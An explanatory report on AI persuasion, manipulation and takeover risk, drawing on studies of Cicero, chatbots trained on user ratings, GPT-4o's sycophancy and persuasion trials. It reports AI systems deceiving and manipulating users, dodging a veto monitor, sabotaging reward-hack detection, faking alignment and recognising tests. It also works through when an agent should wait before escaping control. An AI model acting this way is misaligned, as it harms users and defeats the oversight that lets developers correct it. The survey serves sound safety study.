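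The influence here was benign, since both players wanted to serve more meals. But ordinary records of how people respond to one another gave the agent enough information to learn to steer them, which weakens the reassurance that an agent must first practise on people. Imitation alone would not have produced the new combinations, so this counts as learning to act for the sake of later effects, though only within one short game.

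Meta's AI system Cicero played Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes the system. A planner predicted the other players' moves, partly from their messages, and chose Cicero's moves in response. A language model trained on messages between human players then wrote messages that fitted the planned moves. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

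Meta presented Cicero as largely honest. Its researchers had tied the messages to moves the system intended to make, and they attributed broken promises to changes of plan after the message was sent. Peter Park and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *AI Deception*. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone moved into the North Sea. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany.

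A change of plan does not explain that example well, because the agreement with Germany came before the promise to England. Imitation might explain it, since Diplomacy players constantly lie to one another, and a language model that learned from them could produce a false promise that did not come from a planner. Either way, England ended up with a false belief that helped France, but the transcript alone cannot show whether Cicero created the belief for that purpose.

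Cicero is still the system in this collection most similar to Sadigh's car, because it had an explicit planner and an explicit human model, and it played against real people. Like the car, it planned only a short way ahead and planned again every turn. It also used a learned estimate of how good each position was, which let it take some account of the rest of the game.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

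Companies that run chatbots can use their users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a plentiful, free source of reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from such ratings and some users approve of things that are bad for them. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The team trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

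| Setting | What the simulated users approved of | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | Claim to have made the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
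| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

Most people seeking help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. When only 2% of the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from the background information it received. It encouraged their addictions and gave everyone else sensible advice. One pair of nearly identical conversations differed only in the description of the user's character. The chatbot could target gameable users without being told outright that they were gullible.

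A small minority of users can affect what a chatbot learns from feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of users give 1 point for good advice and 0 for harmful advice, and the other 2% do the opposite. A chatbot that always gives good advice averages 0.98 points, and one that always gives harmful advice averages 0.02. A chatbot that tells the groups apart and gives each the advice it rewards averages 1. That is only 0.02 points more than always giving good advice, but the chatbot loses no points with the majority, and training can reinforce a consistent advantage of that size.

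Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, inspect the conversations and veto the harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. All four versions of the veto helped in some settings, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings. The chatbot then learned to ask users whether they really wanted to go, given the weather, a tactic that got past GPT-4o-mini and would be harder for users to notice.

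Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The safety examples improved some scores without removing the behaviour. Tests can easily miss a chatbot that misbehaves only with certain people. Even a tester who drew 100 users at random from the mixed population would have a 13% chance of meeting no gameable user, and a standard benchmark does not draw its questions from that population.

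The team also let the chatbots write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes after misreading the user's situation, and often treated manipulation as an acceptable means to that end. This looks like planning to manipulate the user, but Williams and colleagues hesitate to treat it as proof. A model's written reasoning may not describe how it produced its answer, and they suspect that training distorted the reasoning to fit replies it had already rewarded.

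The rewards covered one or two replies, but the advice setting still contained a short version of the chain that worries Cohen and others, in which the chatbot changed what a person did and the result changed how the person rated what came next. The team tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attributed this to unstable training. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, which is reasonable, though the experiment did not show it.

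Its other main limitation is that the users were simulated. Williams's team admits that the advice setting was unrealistic, because the users always enjoyed the harmful choice. They point to a separate study with people, by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human ratings taught language models to mislead the raters about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how far these succeed in changing people. Simulated users can help measure how often the tactics are used, but measuring their effect requires people. The paper's experiments measure both with participants in the US, the UK and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health.

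### Chatbots trained on real approval

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the approval of real users. The researchers measured approval by the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI, the company's assistant, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and then trained versions of Llama 3 to score well on that prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety. They compared a baseline that ignored hearts with a moderate version that gave them some weight and an aggressive version that gave them more.

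In a live test with at least a million messages per version, the moderate chatbot received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. The aggressive one received 28% more, or 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain is barely statistically significant, and the true uncertainty is probably greater than the team calculated, because the calculation treats messages as independent even though one person can send many.

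The chatbots had become more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbots learned to say goodbye more often, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the aggressive version. That version sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row to people who had typed gibberish or just "ok".

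This is a good example of short-range reward. An agent that wanted people to keep talking, or to come back the next day, would probably not end conversations for no reason, and it would not cut its follow-up questions by half, as both trained versions did. The goodbyes may not have influenced anyone. They raised the score that the prediction model gave during training, but that model could not distinguish a farewell that caused the heart from one that merely tended to appear with it.

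Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of the user still being active in the second week were 8% higher. Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals that future versions could optimize for, but warn that very long-term signals are hard to predict. Training on retention would no longer reward the chatbot for saying goodbye too soon, but it would reward anything that made people dependent on the chatbot, including influence too slow to affect the rating of a single message.

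A similar problem reached a much larger audience on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised them extravagantly and supported poor decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

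OpenAI traced the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. No test before release was designed to measure sycophancy. About six months earlier, Williams's team had described a far more extreme case in which a model was trained on user ratings and tests did not reveal the problem.

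OpenAI's explanation suggests that the flattery came from short-term reward, and in an earlier post the company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Some of the flattery may also be imitation, since people flatter one another and language models can be sycophantic before any training on ratings. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o was trying to change its users for a later purpose. But the episode shows that a developer can release a model that influences people in ways the developer did not intend, and learn of it from users.

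### An agent and a software maintainer

Chatbots mostly influence people who come to them for conversation, but an agent with a task to finish may meet people who stand in its way. Software maintainers, for example, decide which changes to accept into a program that many others may rely on. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an agent that used false identities to press a maintainer, who refused to give in.

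An agent that invents people to win someone over is attempting deception as defined here, and its case differs in kind from that of the cheerful chatbots. A false identity is useful only if somebody believes in it and acts differently as a result, so the agent appears to be using it to get something that depends on another person's decision. This does not require a long horizon, because the agent needs to plan only as far as the maintainer's answer.

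Imitation is a serious alternative explanation, since the tactic is well documented. In the XZ Utils affair, exposed in 2024, accounts that were probably fake complained for months that the maintainer of a widely used compression tool was too slow, and urged him to share control of the project. He eventually did, and the new co-maintainer inserted a back door. A language model's training data could include many descriptions of that case. Copying a known tactic at a suitable moment takes less foresight than inventing one, but it puts much the same pressure on the target.

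## Could influence over beliefs lead to catastrophe?

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do. To cause a catastrophe through persuasion, an agent would also have to reach powerful people, get them to act, avoid correction, and gain control that no longer depended on their cooperation. Researchers have measured persuasion in large trials, but there is much less evidence about the later steps.

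### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale.

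The team varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

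The second model is a small, working example of the search that Critch and Krueger warned about. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat one version of GPT-4o. Large commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar. A search over a dozen replies is weak evidence about a planner that could test thousands of messages and spread them over months.

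Giving the models information about the participant made little difference to persuasion, even when it included the participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a much better predictor, with each additional claim adding about 0.3 points. These models evidently did not need detailed information about the person they were talking to. This fits the MindGames results, in which o3 succeeded with people but failed to discover what the bot believed.

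The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since a large Llama model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. Still, if a system chooses its replies only for their effect on opinion, its objective does not include accuracy.

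### Against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. In the three experiments on political opinions, the results were:

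| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. In an analysis covering both rounds, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

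The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar limits on length and speed, it lost its lead and did only as well as the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from producing a lot of relevant material quickly, not from a better understanding of people. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05).

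In a fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could each give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser or the neutral AI. Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Changing an opinion and getting someone to act are different skills, though. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, compared 15 combinations of model and conversation. The combinations that changed opinions most did not produce the most action. In a second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting them to act. The average shift in opinion is therefore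 a poor guide to how well an AI could get people to do things for it.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments answered. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

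An agent in regular contact with someone could renew the effect before it faded. Suppose that 40% of an effect survives each month and that separate conversations simply add up. Someone who has one conversation a month would eventually be shifted by

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

times the effect of a single conversation. With weekly conversations, about 80% of the effect survives from one to the next, and the total approaches 4.9 times. This is only an illustration. Repeated arguments probably lose force, while growing trust might make later ones more effective. The decay also seems to slow down, because a steady loss of 60% a month would leave only 1% after five months.

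The best evidence on repeated contact concerns personal advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none.

The AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems of their choice. The result in the title is about people's relationships with one another, not their opinions, but it could also matter for persuasion because someone who finds friends less satisfying to talk to may have fewer chances to hear that the AI is wrong.

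*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who talked to an AI about their relationships over a longer period. Many changes in how they saw the AI and sought advice appeared whether or not it personalised its replies, which suggests that repeated contact itself has an effect. But these changes could also come from spending weeks thinking about one's relationship. *Talk2AI* (2026) is more like the political trials. Its participants discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model for four weeks, so its data could help show whether persuasion accumulates.

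### Outside the laboratory

The participants in Hackenburg's trials had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2026 opinion experiments, they spent a median of 14 minutes with a stranger on a single issue, and nobody argued the other side. In an election, opponents answer each other, and if both sides use the same model, much of its effect may cancel out. Most people also have little interest in long political discussions with a chatbot.

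Some of the trials' limits put the AI at a disadvantage. It had no history with the participants, could not do them favours, and could not approach their friends or colleagues. At least some of these limits do not apply to an assistant that someone uses every day. But the researchers chose what the models argued for, so the trials provide no evidence about whether a model would try to persuade anyone for a purpose of its own.

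### From changed minds to lost control

Persuading the general public is neither necessary nor sufficient for taking power. An agent might need to persuade only a few people, such as an administrator who can grant access to a computer system or an official who can approve a contract. Many such people are hard to reach, and some work under rules that limit what they can do alone. But an AI system already has access to one important group, the developers and auditors who decide whether it is safe. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a system with the wrong objectives could influence this group's judgement.

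How long the influence must last depends on the agent's goal. If an administrator is persuaded to hand over a password, regretting it a few days later may not undo the damage. A political movement that protects an AI from regulation would need supporters for years, and the follow-up results suggest that this would be much harder to achieve.

Larger schemes need more people, any of whom could expose the scheme. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person an agent recruits has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. With 20 recruits, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100, it is about 0.6%. The agent could reduce the risk of being reported by giving people ordinary-looking jobs whose purpose they don't know. Carlsmith points out that it could also pay them, and that copies of one system might coordinate much better than groups of humans.

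People would also have to fail to correct the problem in time. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to make clumsy attempts first, and thinks these could lead to recalls, new laws or even international bans. The software maintainer who refused to give in to an agent's invented identities is a small example of successful resistance. But developers who punish a model for lying may teach it to tell only lies they can't detect, and an agent with a long planning horizon might behave well for years because an early attempt would be too risky. People may also recognise a danger without responding to it, and Carlsmith notes as an example that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

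An agent may also mislead the people responsible for correcting it. But people can change their minds again, so influence alone is an unreliable way to keep permanent control. For that, an agent would probably need something that works without human consent, such as automated factories, weapons or copies of itself on computers that nobody can find. Persuasion might help it get them. The more of the economy runs without human labour, the less the agent would need to keep people persuaded afterwards.

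### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's 2021 report shows how to estimate the probability of a chain like this. He divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
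| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

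The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, not revised figures for the premises.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the result substantially. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the product to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to just under 2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values he found plausible, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He called his figures unstable and said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

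Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also make the total too low, because people rarely give any premise a probability near 100%. They may also fail to imagine fully, when judging later premises, that the earlier ones have come true. If power-seeking AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, for example, we would have learned something alarming about how well people can control it. Carlsmith tried to check for this bias with a three-premise version and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. His total also leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false.

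Cohen's minimum of 39% comes partly from counting the ways humanity could escape catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith counted the steps that catastrophe requires. Cohen's method overestimates the risk if it misses an escape route, while Carlsmith's underestimates it if it misses a route to disaster. Unlike Carlsmith, Cohen also assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070.

The persuasion trials are mainly relevant to Carlsmith's first premise, because he lists persuasion among the tasks that confer real power. The trials show better-than-expert performance in one medium, but they did not test agentic planning or strategic awareness. Someone who considered the first two premises certain and kept his other figures would put the risk at about 10%. That figure includes every route to power, including hacking and new weapons, so the risk from influence over beliefs alone must be lower.

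### Would an unpredictable world protect people?

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that superior intelligence would be of limited use for long-range strategy. They accept that AI may surpass people in many fields, including hacking and software engineering, but argue that small uncertainties grow with time, as in weather forecasting, until a sophisticated prediction is no better than a rule of thumb. An AI might therefore be a far better engineer than a human but have little advantage as a chief executive.

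Barak and Edelman support this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

Barak and Edelman also think the usual comparison between AI and unaided humans is wrong, because people will have AI systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or finding a flaw in a program. An AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people equipped with those systems, who might use them to make important software provably secure. Barak and Edelman conclude that loss of control requires AIs with long-term goals to be much more useful than any other AIs in several important fields.

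They doubt this will happen, partly because long-term goals are hard to train. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end of a task and has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step. It will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about 0.004% of the time, so on the longer task it will almost never receive a reward to learn from. Developers will therefore train mostly on short-term objectives. They argue that a system that earns a separate reward for each piece of software has no reason to sabotage one piece to make later ones easier.

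Finally, Barak and Edelman hope to extract useful short-term components from long-term systems. In the online discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Edelman conceded that this would probably be extremely hard.

Their point about unpredictability is persuasive against elaborate plans that depend on every move going right, but less so against long-term aims. A sailor can't forecast next week's wind but can still reach a distant port by adjusting the sails, and Sadigh's car dealt with uncertain drivers by replanning after every step. Uncertainty can also make power more attractive, since money and computing capacity are useful in many possible futures. An agent that influences people may also make their behaviour easier to predict. The Swedish scores are ambiguous too. They rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average for heads of the smallest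 firms to 0.85 for the largest, and they don't show how useful abilities far outside the human range would be.

Evidence has weakened the argument from training. METR's estimates show that AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2022, although Barak and Edelman would still call such tasks short-term. Krueger's experiments with population-based training showed that a short-term objective does not guarantee short-term behaviour.

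The persuasion trials partly support each side. Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence would help much with social manipulation, and compared it to persuading a dog to give up a bone. AI has since beaten expert persuaders, but it did so within single conversations, through speed and volume, which fits Barak and Edelman's view that AI is strongest at short tasks. The trials did not test their proposed defence, because the debaters could practise with AI but not use it during the conversations. A fairer test would give the human persuaders, or the people they were trying to persuade, an AI assistant.

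Even good defensive tools help only people who know they need them and are willing to pay for them. An agent that avoids detection would face whichever company or office had the weakest protection, rather than humanity's combined resources, at least until someone noticed.

### Does power come from intelligence?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their ancient ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better technology and institutions. An AI system would likewise gain power only as people gave it access and responsibility, which organisations tend to do slowly where mistakes could cause serious harm. Organisations could limit the system's permissions, monitor it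 and keep ways to shut it down without first solving the problem of aligning its goals.

On this view, a dangerous agent would usually fail at less important work long before it threatened humanity. A business would not put an AI in charge of important decisions until it had proved reliable in lesser ones, and a system that pursued its instructions in absurd or harmful ways would not meet that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

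The donation experiment is relevant to that prediction but doesn't refute it. Claude beat trained professionals at getting people to give up money, but the most anyone could lose was £1, and many people are glad to give to a children's charity. A real test would involve a serious loss to the person, which would be hard to arrange ethically.

Their point about institutions is stronger. If an action needs approval from five officials who decide independently, and an agent has a 50% chance of persuading each, it will persuade all five only about 3% of the time. But real officials don't decide independently. They may read the same briefing, trust the first colleague who signs, or consult the same AI model, so five signatures could provide little more protection than one.

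Institutions act through people, so an agent without formal power could gain it by influencing what people believe. Requiring agents to prove they are reliable before giving them power protects against incompetent agents better than against one that understands the test and is planning to gain power. Ordinary testing has failed in easier cases, too, such as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o. That problem was easy to correct because the flattery was obvious and OpenAI still controlled the model. Outsiders would have much less to notice if an agent influenced a few officials privately.

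## Can anyone know in advance what such an agent will aim for?

Nobody can yet reliably establish what a capable agent aims for before people start to depend on it. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. An agent may also act differently during tests than it does otherwise. Some agents may have no stable aim to discover, which would be a different kind of danger from a hidden plan.

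### Training leaves the aim open

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent acts competently in new situations but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides the classic demonstration. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the team moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

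"Get the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Cohen's agent with the camera faces the same kind of ambiguity, between a reward and what it stands for. Including some training levels with the coin elsewhere reduced the problem, but designers can do this only for distinctions they have thought of.

Langosco's team could expose the mistake in minutes by moving the coin. A long planning horizon makes such mistakes harder to expose. Suppose one agent aims to keep a company's customers satisfied, and another aims to make them dependent on it over the next five years. If both would act the same way for the first six months, no training run shorter than that can reward one and penalise the other.

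More recent experiments found that a model can also learn much more than its training covers. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The team had selected the questions, so the 20% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Their follow-up in *Nature* (2026) reported rates as high as 50%.

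In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, and the broad misconduct did not appear. Because the code was the same, the difference suggests that the model was learning what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect with reward hacking, which means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They taught a model about possible hacks and then trained it on real coding tasks that it could hack. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the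 time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made this model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The team had more success when it told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model kept hacking but showed 75–90% less misconduct elsewhere.

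The rates are for a model that the researchers had primed to find hacks, so they don't show how often released models misbehave. Neither experiment shows a model with a plan for the distant future. But they show that developers can't infer an agent's aim from its reward alone, because what a model learns from a reward also depends on how it interprets its situation.

### The testing dilemma

If training does not settle the agent's aim, testing may not reveal it either. Cohen and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that the most important test of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, whether it would escape human control if it could, is either unreliable or unsafe. An agent that recognises it has no real chance to escape during the test may behave well in order to be released, but if developers give it a real chance, it may take it. Cohen and colleagues base their proposal for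 regulation on this dilemma.

Researchers could try to trick the agent with a convincing fake opportunity. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this would probably work for a while, but he worries that it would stop working without warning as soon as one agent saw through the trick. By then, researchers might have hundreds of papers showing that the method works on the most advanced agents available, but none would be evidence about an agent that can recognise a test.

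An agent with a long planning horizon doesn't even need to be sure that it is in a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sees a chance to escape and thinks there is a 30% probability that the chance is fake. Escaping is worth 1 to it, and getting caught is worth 0, so trying now is worth 0.7. If it waits k steps, it expects a chance that it can be 99% sure of. Waiting is better when

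0.99 × γᵏ > 0.7,

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the agent will wait for at most three steps. With γ = 0.999, it will wait for up to 346. Patient agents are therefore harder to catch with a fake opportunity, even if they are no better at spotting one.

The dilemma is less severe for weaker agents. Developers can safely give an agent a real opportunity that it lacks the ability to use, and imperfect tricks are still useful if they are varied enough. If a dangerous agent has a 50% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, and misbehaves whenever it doesn't, it would pass 20 tests about once in a million attempts. With a 99% chance, it would pass all 20 about 82% of the time. Real tests also tend to resemble one another, so an agent that recognises one will probably recognise others.

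### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it rather than using it. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models at 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92.

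In that experiment, researchers asked the models whether they were in a test. In Anthropic's 2025 safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model raised the possibility unprompted in about 13% of transcripts from one automated set of tests. The figure includes only suspicions that the model wrote down.

There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning to make o3 more aware of being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. They could not rule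 out that part of the improvement came from o3 recognising tests.

These figures are for models from 2025, and more capable models have appeared since. Developers can also make tests more realistic, so the gap may not always widen in the models' favour.

### What a questionnaire measures

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, rather than putting the model in it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are poor evidence about an agent built on the same model. To build the agent, developers put the model inside a scaffold, software that feeds it information and turns its output into actions.

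They give the example of a model that learns that its developer will replace it tomorrow. A questionnaire would state this plainly, point out that the model could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A working agent would see office chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, and an email announcing an upgrade. It would have to realize that the email was about its own replacement, work out that it could copy itself, and think of doing so. It would also have far more options than yes or no, and each action would change what it saw next.

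A questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour and report it honestly. Psychologists who use questionnaires have to show that people who describe themselves as outgoing actually behave that way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young find that such evidence is missing for AI agents, though they call their case preliminary and the matter an open empirical question. Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment supports their case, because its model passed chat-style tests but misbehaved as an agent.

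### A stable aim or a hot mess?

So far, the discussion has assumed that the agent has some aim for training to shape and tests to reveal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, questioned that assumption by asking whether models fail consistently, as they would if they were pursuing a wrong goal, or at random. They ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

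error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. The study defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake to 1 for a model whose mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a robot should stop 20 metres along a track. If it always stops at 17 metres, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0, so its incoherence is 0. If it stops at 17 metres half the time and at 23 the other half, its average stopping point is correct, its variance is 9, and its incoherence is 1. The total error is 9 in both cases.

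The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

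Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards a mathematical optimum. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but the bias shrank faster, so they seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

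Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would weaken the argument for catastrophe, which depends on an agent pursuing the same goal for a long time.

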